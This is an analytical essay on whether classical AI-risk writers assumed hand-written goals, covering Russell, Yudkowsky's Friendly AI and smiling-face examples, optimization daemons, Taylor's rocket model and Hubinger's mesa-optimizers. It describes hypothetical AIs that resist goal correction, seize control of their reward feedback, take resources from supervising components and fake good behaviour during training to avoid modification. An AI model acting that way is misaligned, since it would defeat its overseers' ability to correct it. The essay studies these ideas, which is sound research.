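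The machine's guesses about human preferences can therefore be incomplete, as the list was, though people are more likely to notice if the machine asks first. Someone also still has to write the top-level aim of satisfying human preferences, and the machine learns only what those preferences are. This gives the research claim some support, because Russell's alternative to the standard model also assumes that engineers can install an explicit aim in a machine and keep track of its uncertainty.

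### Machines that imitate text

A language model is a good test of how far the standard model reaches. In the first stage of training, the model reads a piece of text and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on each token is

$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{actual next token}),$$

so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11. People choose this formula, and the training process lowers the average loss over an enormous amount of text. By Russell's account of supervised learning, predictive accuracy is the purpose that people have put into the machine.

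But a machine that pursued low loss would want the world to be full of predictable sentences, much as the social media program does better with predictable users. This stage of training doesn't reward that, because the text already exists and the model's guesses can't change what it will have to predict next. It can lower its loss only by predicting better. When people later use the model to write an email, there is usually no loss to lower. A fixed training objective therefore doesn't by itself make a machine that pursues a fixed objective. If the finished model acts as if it wanted something, it may well have learned to do so from the people whose writing it was trained to continue.

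Russell already had a category for such machines in 2019. He called a program that goes straight from perception to action a reflex agent, and said that it carries out its designer's objective without representing it. An emergency braking system, for instance, has no representation of people's wish not to be run over. He added that learning from examples can produce much more powerful reflex agents, such as machine translation systems. LeCun had made much the same point about trained systems in the debate.

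Elsewhere in the book Russell questions whether even a system trained by reward has the purpose people ascribe to it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo seems to have the purpose of winning. But when it calculates that its opponent can force a win, it plays more or less at random instead of setting a trap. Russell calls it an oversimplification to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning, and describes the program as the result of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. He concludes that arguments beginning "suppose that robot R has purpose P" are fine for building intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines.

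Two pages earlier, though, he makes just this kind of argument. He writes that if people train an AI system by giving it feedback, "the inevitable result" is that it works out how to control them and forces them to give it the highest reward all the time. That follows if the system learns to pursue the reward itself. If it learns to pursue something else that went along with reward in training, it might still be dangerous, but it would have no particular reason to take control of the feedback. Companies have since trained language models this way, usually after the imitation stage. This brings them closer to Russell's standard model, because their own outputs now affect their score, but it still doesn't determine what they pursue, as the coin-seeking game agent showed.

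In *If We Succeed*, Russell mentioned the language model GPT-3 and its "intriguing abilities", but he still described the danger as machines taking control in pursuit of fixed objectives, "ones that we ourselves have inserted". He also thought the field would probably move during the following decade from relying on deep learning alone to building systems from separate parts whose meaning people can state. His remedy would be easier to install in such a system. Four years later, the field relies on large neural networks more than ever.

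By the spring of 2023, Russell was describing a different danger. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), he asked whether systems that learn to imitate people might end up aligned with them by accident, and said it depends on the kind of goal they learn. Some goals are common, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change, and everybody is happy whoever achieves them. Others are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever has them. If Russell wants to drink coffee, he isn't satisfied when the robot drinks it, and the same is true of wanting to rule the universe. He concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment", because people have many indexical goals and a machine that copied them would get worse as it became more capable.

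Russell meant his own design to avoid this. In *Human Compatible*, a robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what the family will eat without becoming a vegetarian. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, made the same point in an explanation of assistance games, saying that the robot should learn how much coffee matters to the person without coming to want any itself. A machine trained to imitate has no built-in separation between learning what people want and coming to want it too. If it learns from human writing to seek power, nobody inserted that objective, and it isn't in the loss function.

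That is a learned goal, and the engineers may not be able to tell it is there. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that July, Russell (2023) described the internal workings of large language models as opaque. Wiener advised being quite sure of the purpose put into the machine, but people can be sure of a language model's loss function and still not know what purpose, if any, the model has.

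## What Yudkowsky wrote about how an AI would get its goals

Critics accuse Yudkowsky more often than any other classical AI-risk writer of assuming hand-written goals, and his early work contains passages they can cite. From 2001 until at least 2008, he wanted people to build AI out of parts they understood, including the part that determines its goals. But he didn't expect everyone to build it that way, and he doubted that programmers could simply write down a good goal. So for each passage, it matters whether he was planning his own institute's AI or predicting what others would build.

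### A goal system for fallible programmers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) designed a goal system for a "seed AI", a machine that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. He called an AI Friendly if it would benefit people and not harm them. The document is the best evidence that he once planned to design a machine's motives by hand. Its diagrams show goals as boxes joined by arrows, with numbers for how desirable each goal is. The programmers teach the AI by typing sentences such as "X is Friendly".

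Yudkowsky spent little of *Creating Friendly AI* on what the AI should want. He distinguished three problems: content, which was getting an AI to decide a particular case correctly; acquisition, which was getting it to learn such decisions; and structure, which was getting it to want to learn them. He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and wrote that the field "does not consist of drawing up endless lists of proscriptions".

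His reason was that programmer error was "nearly certain", and a machine that treats its goals as correct by definition will resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers try to delete the third. It predicts that its future self will work towards all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so refusing is better by the goals it has now.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. In his example, the AI starts out 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It believes that programmers almost never condemn a Friendly action (once in 10,000 cases) and that they condemn an unFriendly one nine times in ten. If a programmer types that the action is unFriendly, then by Bayes' rule

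$$P(\text{unFriendly} \mid \text{told so}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.999.$$

One sentence typed by the programmers moves the AI from 90% confidence that the action is good to 99.9% confidence that it is bad. The AI has no motive to silence the programmers, because they know something it is trying to find out. Russell's hotel-booking robot does not disable its off switch for much the same reason.

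A comic dialogue in the document illustrates how this could go wrong. A programmer tells an AI "Love thy mommy and daddy", and it starts turning the universe into copies of him. He objects, but the AI sees no reason to change its goal, because that would mean fewer copies. A second AI aims for his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain to maximize that satisfaction. A third accepts his correction, but it has already converted the Midwest. Only the fourth, which remembers having been wrong before, stops to ask what he meant.

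The first AI in this story closely resembles the genie that Pinker ridicules, since a person gives it an instruction and it takes the instruction literally. The remedy is to change the AI's attitude to the instruction, which stays the same in all four versions. Yudkowsky also warned that programmers could easily fake this change. They might attach a number to each goal, let the number rise and fall with what they type, and call it a probability. The AI would then probably end up pursuing the signals that move the numbers.

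Critics can fairly cite this as a hand-designed goal system, because people would build the machinery and type in its first beliefs about what is good, including the belief that programmers know what "Friendliness" refers to. But they wouldn't write the final goal, because under this design nobody has the final version. The plan resembles Russell's in that respect.

The diagrams make the plan look more like GOFAI than it was. Yudkowsky told readers not to worry about "the classical-AI look", and explained that a box marked with a goal might stand for a complex of memories and generalized experiences. He theorized at the time that an AI's thoughts would consist of concepts it had abstracted from its senses, and developed this theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a 2007 paper. But the theory is about how the AI thinks, and we can learn little from it about where the AI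 would get its goals.

### Breeding a chess player

The 2001 document also covers machines whose goals nobody designs. Yudkowsky imagined somebody copying an AI many times, mutating the copies at random and keeping the ones that play chess best. The process would preserve only what helps to win games. Even if the first AI explicitly wanted to reproduce, and played chess because winning was the only way to reproduce, that wish would eventually collapse into a simple drive to win. He thought this process might produce a superintelligence if it had enough computing power, on the order of $10^{25}$ operations per second. He wrote that the result probably wouldn't be Friendly, and added, "I don't know what it would be."

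Yudkowsky considered evolution a poor way to build AI, and the Singularity Institute didn't plan to use it. But evolutionary methods were popular with academics, so he thought projects that used them might have ten times the money and hardware of their nearest rivals, perhaps enough to build AI first. He concluded that "Evolution is Not Safe".

In 2001, Yudkowsky was already warning that another project might create a superintelligence with a goal that no one had written. He considered this less likely than his default case, a single seed AI designed for self-improvement. The idea of evolved goals stayed in his work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, argued that evolutionary pressure would select AIs whose values maximize their own reproduction.

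The 2001 document also mentions neural networks, in a table that sets hopeful assumptions beside cautious ones. Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets" as a hopeful assumption, because an AI that couldn't understand its own network couldn't rewrite its goals, so whatever its makers had trained into it might last. He advised designers not to count on this, and to assume that people couldn't see what the AI was thinking and that it could hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried.

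### Smiling faces and cloudy days

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a goal going wrong was based on a safety plan that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they had learned into more intelligent machines as innate emotional values. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the intelligent machine had been doing, and their unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard wanted the machine's main emotion to be unconditional love for all humans.

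Yudkowsky criticized the plan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and Oxford University Press published in 2008. The draft (Yudkowsky 2006) divides failures into two kinds that can overlap. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. A technical failure happens when the AI doesn't work as its makers think, because they have misunderstood their own code.

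In Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure, people write the AI's goal. Programmers who believe in communism build an AI to bring it about. They want people to be happier and work less, but the goal they give the AI is communism, their means to those ends. The AI has no way to reconsider that goal when it learns more about the results. Yudkowsky thought a programmer who knew decision theory probably wouldn't be tempted to make this mistake. His example of a technical failure was Hibbard's plan, and he illustrated it with an old story about the US Army.

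In the story, researchers want a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They have 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and they train the network on half of each set. It classifies the other 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky could never find an original source for the story and said that it might not be true, but the problem he used it to explain doesn't depend on whether it happened.

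A network that has learned to recognize smiles might make a similar mistake. While the AI is weak, it seems to work because it can get smiles only by pleasing people. But nobody has shown the network a microscopic picture of a smiley face, and it might classify one as a smile. If the AI became powerful enough to rearrange matter, it could get far more of what it values by filling the galaxy with those pictures.

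The programmers choose the examples, and training produces a rule they didn't intend, as with the cleaning robot that chased dark patches. Yudkowsky described this failure 15 years before Langosco and colleagues produced a related one in a video game.

The example still gives engineers more control than they have over most modern systems. Under Hibbard's plan, they train the recognizer separately, freeze it and build it into the AI, and Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would then pursue exactly what the recognizer rewards. The smiling-face machine fails because it pursues a score that is wrong, whereas the agent in the coin game had a correct score but learned to pursue something else.

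Later readers could easily miss that the code in Yudkowsky's example is a trained network. When Loosemore quoted Yudkowsky's definition of a technical failure, he replaced "the code" with "motivation code of the AI" in brackets. His wording fairly describes where the fault lies, but it suggests a list of motives that somebody typed.

### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard saw a draft and objected on 5 June 2006. He said he had never proposed using networks like the army's. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Hibbard used the term only to mean separating a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, which Yudkowsky did as well. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one, so an AI able to run the galaxy could too.

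In an email exchange that Hibbard put online, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, as could any program that checks whether two pictures have the same pixels. But he distinguished telling pictures apart from classifying them. To decide whether a smiley face belongs with the smiles or with the boats and cats, the AI needs to know what its makers care about, and the picture doesn't contain that information.

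He then imagined the reverse case, in which the researchers wanted to sort sunny days from cloudy ones and used the same photographs with the same labels. A slightly different algorithm might have learned to detect tanks, and they would have called it stupid for not noticing the weather. More computing power wouldn't help in either case, because the labels fit both rules equally well.

Hibbard replied that people agree about nearly all classifications and that everyone knows a molecular smiley face isn't a human. He wrote that an intelligent enough machine would learn to match this consensus "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". But the machine would first have to value agreement with humans, and training can reward only signs of agreement. In 2004, Hibbard had proposed an extra layer in which people's expressions of agreement teach the machine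 what happiness is. Yudkowsky thought that a machine trained this way might fill the universe with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard had a better point about reinforcement learning itself. Yudkowsky had told him that it was not "adequate to intelligence", so Hibbard asked why he worried about whether it leads to friendliness, since a machine that can't become intelligent is no threat. Part of their disagreement was about the term, which Hibbard used so broadly that it covered natural selection and even the scientific method. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he said reinforcement learning lacked something, Hibbard would claim it was included.

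Yudkowsky took trained goals seriously enough to make one his main illustration of technical failure, but the remark shows that he didn't expect the method to produce the intelligence that would make such a goal dangerous. The smiling-face machine is therefore good evidence of how he thought goals could fail, but poor evidence that he foresaw today's trained systems.

By 2006, both men had changed their views since their 2001 papers. Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognizer, and said he would step in if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from his first paper. He now thought the machine should go on learning to recognize people and their emotions. When he suggested that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps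 a standard piece of probability theory. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. The 2001 design therefore doesn't show how he now thought people should build an AI.

### Neither examples nor definitions

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man tries to use it to save his mother from a burning building. He can't explain what "save" means, so he asks for her to be far from the middle of the building. A gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The device has no mind, so it can't have misunderstood him or ignored what he really meant.

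The man enters the condition directly, much as a programmer might enter a goal, but he does so because the story is about how much a short description leaves out. The story would work just as well if he had trained the device on photographs of rescues that all happened to end with somebody far from a building. It leaves open whether a machine could learn the missing details from people. It is evidence that Yudkowsky thought human wishes were complicated, but it reveals almost nothing about how he expected an AI to get its goals.

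In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky addressed learning directly. He returned to Hibbard's plan and asked how much an AI can learn from a set of labelled pictures. If each picture has four pixels, each black or white, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible pictures. A rule for recognizing smiles classifies each picture as a smile or not, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. If people label 12 of the pictures, 16 rules still fit every label, and each unlabelled picture counts as a smile under exactly half of those rules.

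Yudkowsky used the example of black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ such pictures and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible rules for sorting them into two classes, so no realistic number of labelled examples could narrow the rules down to one. How a system classifies a new picture depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when all of them fit the examples.

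This proves that examples alone are not enough, but not that a machine will learn a bad rule. Real learning systems are much more likely to learn some rules than others, and this bias may often lead them to the rule people had in mind. Hibbard was right that machines would learn to tell faces from smiley faces. The harder cases are those that the people choosing the examples never thought about. Yudkowsky imagined showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it whether to end life support for Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose case had divided the country. No one in ancient Greece had been on life support, so nobody labelling the pictures would have had to consider the question.

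Yudkowsky concluded that a solution had to go beyond both "induction on human-labeled training data" and "human-generated intensional definitions", meaning definitions that people write. He therefore rejected trained goals as well as programmed ones, and he spent most of the essay on trained goals. This is some of the strongest evidence against the textual claim.

Yudkowsky then granted, for the sake of argument, that the AI would learn exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Once it was powerful enough, he wrote, it would tear off somebody's face, fix it in a permanent smile and start making copies. In this version the AI has learned the category perfectly, and the problem is that its makers chose smiles as the target. Pinker's reply that only a fool would choose such a target works better here than against the smiley-face version, in which a careful engineer might choose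 a good target and the AI might still learn the wrong rule.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed his own alternative, coherent extrapolated volition. The idea was roughly that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He told Hibbard that the problem with labels leads to this idea, because a person who knew more might want to change the labels too.

Under this plan, programmers don't build even the outcomes they most want into the AI. In a 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described a superintelligence he would like, which sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and then disappears, but he wrote that he was "barred from programming any such consideration directly into a Friendly AI". Programmers would still have to build by hand a procedure for working out what people want, which may be what Max Harms meant by a "meta-process".

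### An exact art, and other people's AI

Yudkowsky's recommendations are the strongest evidence that classical AI-risk writing assumed hand-programmed goals. In a 2006 draft, he observed that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do. But engineers can make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. For a chip with 155 million transistors, they guide a computer through a formal proof that the design is correct. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could check changes to its own code in a similar way, so that its goals would stay the same however often it rewrote itself. At the end of the draft, he wrote that people had to create AI "as the exact application of an exact art".

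That passage also helps with the argument between Collier and Harms over what Yudkowsky believed in 2006. He didn't think an AI would want to change its values as it grew smarter, just as he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder, but he worried that it might change them by mistake. The smiling-face machine behaves well until it becomes superintelligent, then turns disastrous without changing its values, because it has new ways to satisfy them. So Collier is right that Yudkowsky wanted people to craft AI and feared a sudden change, and Harms is right that he thought much of the danger came from the goal people had supplied at the start.

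Yudkowsky's warnings about what others might build are quite different from his own plan. He wrote that one path to catastrophe was an AI that came about through an "accretion of working algorithms", much as natural selection produced people. Its makers would have no deep understanding of how the whole system worked, and would believe without good reason that it was friendly. He argued elsewhere in the chapter that faster computers make this easier, because researchers with more computing power can succeed with less understanding. This path is close to how companies now make large models, though he didn't call it the most likely one.

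In the chapter, he also objected to the AI methods of the day. He wrote that neural networks were opaque and hard to make transparent. Evolutionary programming produced code that usually did what people asked under tested conditions, but that might also do "something else on the side". He feared that the field would end up with powerful, mature techniques for building AI, none of which could make it Friendly, and would have to redo three decades of work.

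These objections support the research claim more than the textual claim. Someone who believes that safe AI has to be transparent and provable will work on designs whose goals people can inspect, and that work may not apply to a network whose goals nobody can find. But that person can still expect others to build such a network first.

### A computer the size of the moon

Yudkowsky's clearest statement about both old-fashioned AI and neural networks came in a 2008 blog post on logical and connectionist AI ("connectionist" is an older term for AI based on neural networks). He wrote that people who heard he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by people. He attributed the question to good marketing.

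He wrote that GOFAI systems would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon". Many of them represented the world with what he called suggestively named LISP tokens. For example, a LISP program might use the rule that all humans are mortal to conclude that Socrates, a human, is mortal. But the program would contain no other information about humans, and it would work equally well if the programmer replaced the word "human" with a random string of letters. So he had publicly rejected the kind of AI that some critics say he took for granted.

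He wasn't hopeful about neural networks either. He wrote that they too had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, and that it was silly to keep selling them as a revolution. In the comments he added, "I'm no fan of neurons."

Yudkowsky treats the mathematics with more respect in the post. Early networks had a single layer of adjustable weights, so they couldn't compute even a simple rule such as "one or the other but not both". Adding layers whose outputs aren't simple sums of their inputs solves this, but researchers then needed a way to work out which weights had caused a mistake. Backpropagation, which most training still relies on, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would affect it. Every weight is then moved slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

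Yudkowsky thought this was obvious in hindsight and was amazed that it had taken 17 years to discover. He found a network easier to analyse than a logical program, because the network does its work on the computer, where he could look at it, while the logical program relies on what was in the head of the person who typed the symbols. This is in tension with his complaint two years earlier that networks are opaque, although a system can be open to mathematical analysis without anyone knowing what it has learned.

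He objected most to the argument that logic had failed, so intelligence must work in the opposite way, and neural networks were the opposite of logic. He answered that thousands of failures don't reveal what will succeed. So in 2008 he was forecasting neither symbolic AI nor neural networks. Quoting only his remark about the moon can make him look as if he saw deep learning coming, while quoting only his jokes about networks can make him look like a believer in symbolic rules.

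He eventually changed his mind about how far neural networks could go. In a 2023 TED talk, he described modern AI as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that engineers nudge until they start to work. He guessed that something smarter than humanity was at most two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It is less clear when he changed his mind. He has reportedly admitted misjudging the timing, but readers who looked for a dated announcement haven't found one, and the AlphaGo story is only hearsay. He had already called neural networks opaque in 2006, when he didn't think they would succeed, and that complaint barely changed.

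## Optimization daemons and goals that nobody programmed

Yudkowsky eventually used the term "optimization daemon" for an optimizer with its own goal that arises inside a system under strong optimization pressure. This is one way an AI could get a goal that no programmer chose. He described the idea in *Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the entry to "probably in 2016".

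An optimizer, in this sense, searches through possibilities and keeps the ones that score well by some standard. Natural selection counts as one because it keeps the genes that leave the most copies. It eventually produced human brains, which are also optimizers because they search through possible plans. In Yudkowsky's terms, this makes humans daemons of natural selection. At first, pursuing the brains' goals reliably led to leaving descendants, so natural selection favoured those brains. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their circumstances changed so much that pursuing their goals no longer reliably spread their genes.

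Human kindness also came from an evolutionary process that had none, but Yudkowsky warned against expecting the same luck with AI. The orthogonality thesis implies that a very capable new optimizer could have almost any goal.

In his AI example, an AGI optimizes one of its internal systems so heavily that the system is taken over by a daemon whose goal is something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. He gave no details, but it might happen like this. The AGI needs a better program for scheduling its computations, so it generates a million candidates, keeps the ones that finish the most work, varies them and repeats. Programs with more memory finish more work, so the search may favour a program that plans how to get memory, even though neither the engineers nor the AGI specified that goal. This is harmless while the program can only move small jobs around. If it becomes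 a good enough planner, it may take memory from the parts of the AGI that were supposed to supervise it.

### Four ways to avoid a daemon

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anything applies optimization pressure. One is that people know, on reliable grounds, that the pressure is too weak to create a daemon. He believed the pressure was weak enough in every system of the time, but he didn't think anyone could be sure of it.

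Another is that the search covers only things too simple to contain a daemon. Yudkowsky's example was a neural network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which would "probably not erupt daemons no matter how hard you optimize them". Such a network could have more than ten times as many neurons as a human brain, but information would pass through it in only three steps, which leaves little room for comparing plans. This exemption doesn't cover modern language models, which have dozens of layers and take their own output as input as they write.

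The other two conditions depend on the AI. It might understand optimization well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. Yudkowsky warned that a rule against one kind of daemon could lead to the most similar kind it doesn't cover, much as Russell's coffee robot digs a moat when its makers forbid it to disable people. The AI might instead create only helpers that share all its goals and safety properties. For example, if it has a limited task and a shutdown button, its helpers must keep to the same task and stop when somebody presses the same button.

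An AI that can meet these last two conditions already has goals, and the danger is that it loses control of something it has made. That is different from an AI whose first goals come from training. Yudkowsky's remark about three-layer networks shows that he was also thinking about training, since that is how people optimize a network. But he didn't explain how a network would pick up a goal from training, and the entry was one of many on the site.

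A defender can fairly cite the entry as proof that Yudkowsky had, before large language models existed, named the problem of a goal nobody wrote, though a critic could reasonably answer that the AGI in his main example might still have started with a hand-written goal. The entry came about two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, when most of the classical arguments were already in print.

### Birth control and the human engineer

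The comparison with evolution is older than the term. On 31 December 2003, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, why people aren't faithful servants of their genes and what this meant for anyone trying to build a friendly AI. He later republished the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

Dai thought evolution had kept people spreading their genes in two ways, through built-in desires and through philosophies learned in childhood that justify having children. Birth control had made the desires easy to get around, and the best philosophy evolution had produced was belief in a God who wants people to be fertile. He concluded that a superintelligence would easily bypass any "hardwired desires or constraints that we place on it", and might find people's arguments for being friendly to humans as silly as that belief.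 He hoped people could prevent this by building only one superintelligence, or by stopping several from discussing philosophy with each other. He later thought this last part had aged badly.

Dai compares evolution, where nobody programs a goal, to an AI that finds a way around the desires people hardwired into it. His message is therefore an early example of the analogy, but much weaker evidence that anyone expected an AI to learn its goals. It also had little influence. Dai says he had largely forgotten it, and he thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He remembers hearing people at a MIRI workshop discuss a related distinction, between "inner" and "outer" alignment, and thinking it was new.

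"Reinvented" may be too strong, because Yudkowsky had published his own version of the analogy in *Thou Art Godshatter* in 2007. He wrote that evolution had given animals rewards that went along with reproduction, such as the taste of fatty food, long before any animal could plan far ahead. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards, which took a much simpler change than rebuilding the brain around reproduction. "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and people ended up loving chocolate, Bach and sex with contraception.

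Yudkowsky was explaining people, but his account could almost describe a trained AI. A process rewards whatever correlates with its target, the system becomes more capable, and it pursues the rewarded things in situations where they no longer lead to the target. Yudkowsky, however, contrasted evolution with programmers, who can type in the instructions they want. In his account, a human engineer who noticed that the brain had started to plan would have declared the goal explicitly and avoided the problem of condoms.

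Critics can use that contrast. In 2007 Yudkowsky described the splintering as a mistake that a competent engineer would avoid by writing the goal down, which engineers who train a neural network can't do. But he did apply some of the lesson to AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that he had once convinced a would-be AGI builder that it wasn't enough to find the right fitness metric for an evolutionary algorithm. It's unclear whether he meant that nobody could find the right metric, or that evolution could produce the wrong goal even with the right one.

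### A rocket to Neptune

In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote two posts asking whether an ideally rational agent would have a daemon problem. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, she imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent could think about rockets directly, or it could simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that works but carries robots programmed to pursue the aliens' values.

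Her toy model makes this precise with a hash function, which scrambles any string of symbols into bits that nobody can predict without running it. A rocket design works only if its hash starts with 100 zeros, so a random guess has a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of working. The aliens know two working designs, an honest one and a treacherous one, and they send the treacherous one. The agent can verify that the design works but could never have found it. It would rather have a treacherous rocket than none, so it builds it.

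Taylor found it odd that the aliens knew something the agent didn't, even though the agent was running the simulation. An ideal agent should be able to learn whatever its subagents know and then choose the honest design without asking them. She credited most of this reasoning to Paul Christiano, who also worked on learning from human preferences.

Twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she decided that this probably wasn't true in general. She now expected even the most efficient agents to have daemons and to use some of their resources to control them, much as a whale uses resources to fight cancer. This might take a lot of resources. If the world spends 10% more on security against nations, each nation spends 10% more on security against its cities, and so on for ten levels, the total would be $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6 times as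 high, assuming the increases multiply. One commenter doubted that a well-built mind would have the problem at all, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

Taylor modelled an agent as a tree, with a "supergoal" at the top and subagents with their own subgoals below it. She asked how the supergoal could become corrupted as it passed down the tree, not how the agent got it. This gives the research claim some support, because even work on goals that nobody wrote could, at MIRI in 2017, start with an agent that already had a clearly defined goal.

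Christiano applied the idea more directly to learning. In *Open question* (2018), he considered a program that predicts well only because it has reasoned that doing so serves its own ends, and that might later decide to stop. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain such a daemon. If the daemon always answers yes to "Should I predict well?", one could replace the reasoning with a fixed yes. The circuit would then be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well. This suggests that the smallest circuit is safe, but Christiano hadn't proved it and thought the opposite answer would be even more interesting. In another post, which LessWrong Wiki quotes, he provisionally granted that daemons would be catastrophic "if you couldn't train robust models". By then he was treating them as a problem for trained systems.

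### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues turned this worry into a theory of trained systems in 2019. They called the training process the base optimizer, and a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, taking "mesa" from a Greek word they translate as "below". They hoped the new term would replace "optimization daemon", which they thought made people picture something too human. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, rather than something inside it, when the network works by searching for actions that score well on some objective. This "mesa-objective", they wrote, "is not specified directly by the programmers".

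They also explained why training might produce such a network. Suppose that training has a budget $P$ of optimization to spend, and that the system will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different strategy. Training can spend the budget on ready-made habits for each situation, or it can spend part of it, $f(x)$, on a system that does an amount $x$ of searching whenever it acts. The total optimization behind each action is then

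$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best choice with two situations is $x = 1$, and nearly all of the total comes from habits. With 40 situations, the best choice is $x = 20$, which gives a total of 35, compared with 25 from habits alone. The advantage of building a system that searches therefore grows as the world becomes more varied. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

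Such a network could have the wrong goal even if people chose the training objective well, just as the cleaning robot could learn to chase dark patches. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a system that has the wrong goal, understands what training rewards, and behaves well so that training won't alter its goal. Such a system would have to care about what happens after its next adjustment, know that it is in training, and expect the threat of modification to end. They called their work "still only speculative" and were certain that the systems of 2019 didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

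This is the clearest statement in classical AI-risk writing that an AI's goal might come from training and differ from anything its makers wrote. Readers can easily project that idea onto earlier texts. LessWrong's *Mesa-optimization* now explains the concept through gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, and lists "optimization daemons" as an earlier name for it, so someone who starts there could conclude that Yudkowsky's entry was mainly about training.

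The evolution analogy supports less than its use in these arguments might suggest. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the EA Forum, separates the claim that people don't aim to spread their genes from the more controversial claim that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness would produce a bad future. The first claim shows that an optimizer can produce a mind with goals other than the one it was optimized for, but not that training a neural network will do so. In *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a critic agrees that both processes can leave a system with misaligned values but argues that they work too differently to produce the same kinds. Genes built reward circuits that steer a person's learning throughout life, and the critic sees technical reasons why neural networks wouldn't develop anything similar.

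The 2019 paper also keeps part of the older picture. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Nobody wrote that objective by hand, so the objection to hand-written goals doesn't apply to this theory. But a critic who objects to the single maximizing agent, as Karnofsky and Drexler did, can still object to it.

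Hubinger and colleagues pointed out a gap in earlier research on corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it. That research had focused on finding a utility function that would make a rational agent corrigible. But even if somebody found such a function and trained a system on it, the system might learn a different objective and resist correction anyway. This was a gap in MIRI's own work, since its researchers had co-written the best-known paper on corrigibility four years earlier, and MIRI also supported the paper that described the gap.

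## Bostrom's account of evolved, trained and programmed goals

Two years before Yudkowsky's entry on daemons, Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful enough search might begin to act like an agent even though nobody had designed it as one. The warning takes up only a few pages, and the book is better known for a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. That machine looks very much like the one critics complain about.

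### Two versions of the paperclip machine

Bostrom had introduced the machine in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), as an example of a completely arbitrary goal. In that version, a "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing a goal system. The resulting superintelligence, whose only goal is to make paperclips, fills first the earth and then space with paperclip factories.

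In the 2014 version, an AI that manages a factory "is given the final goal" of making as many paperclips as possible. Someone did want paperclips in this version, but not that many. This is much closer to Pinker's genie, though Bostrom doesn't explain how anyone gave the AI its goal.

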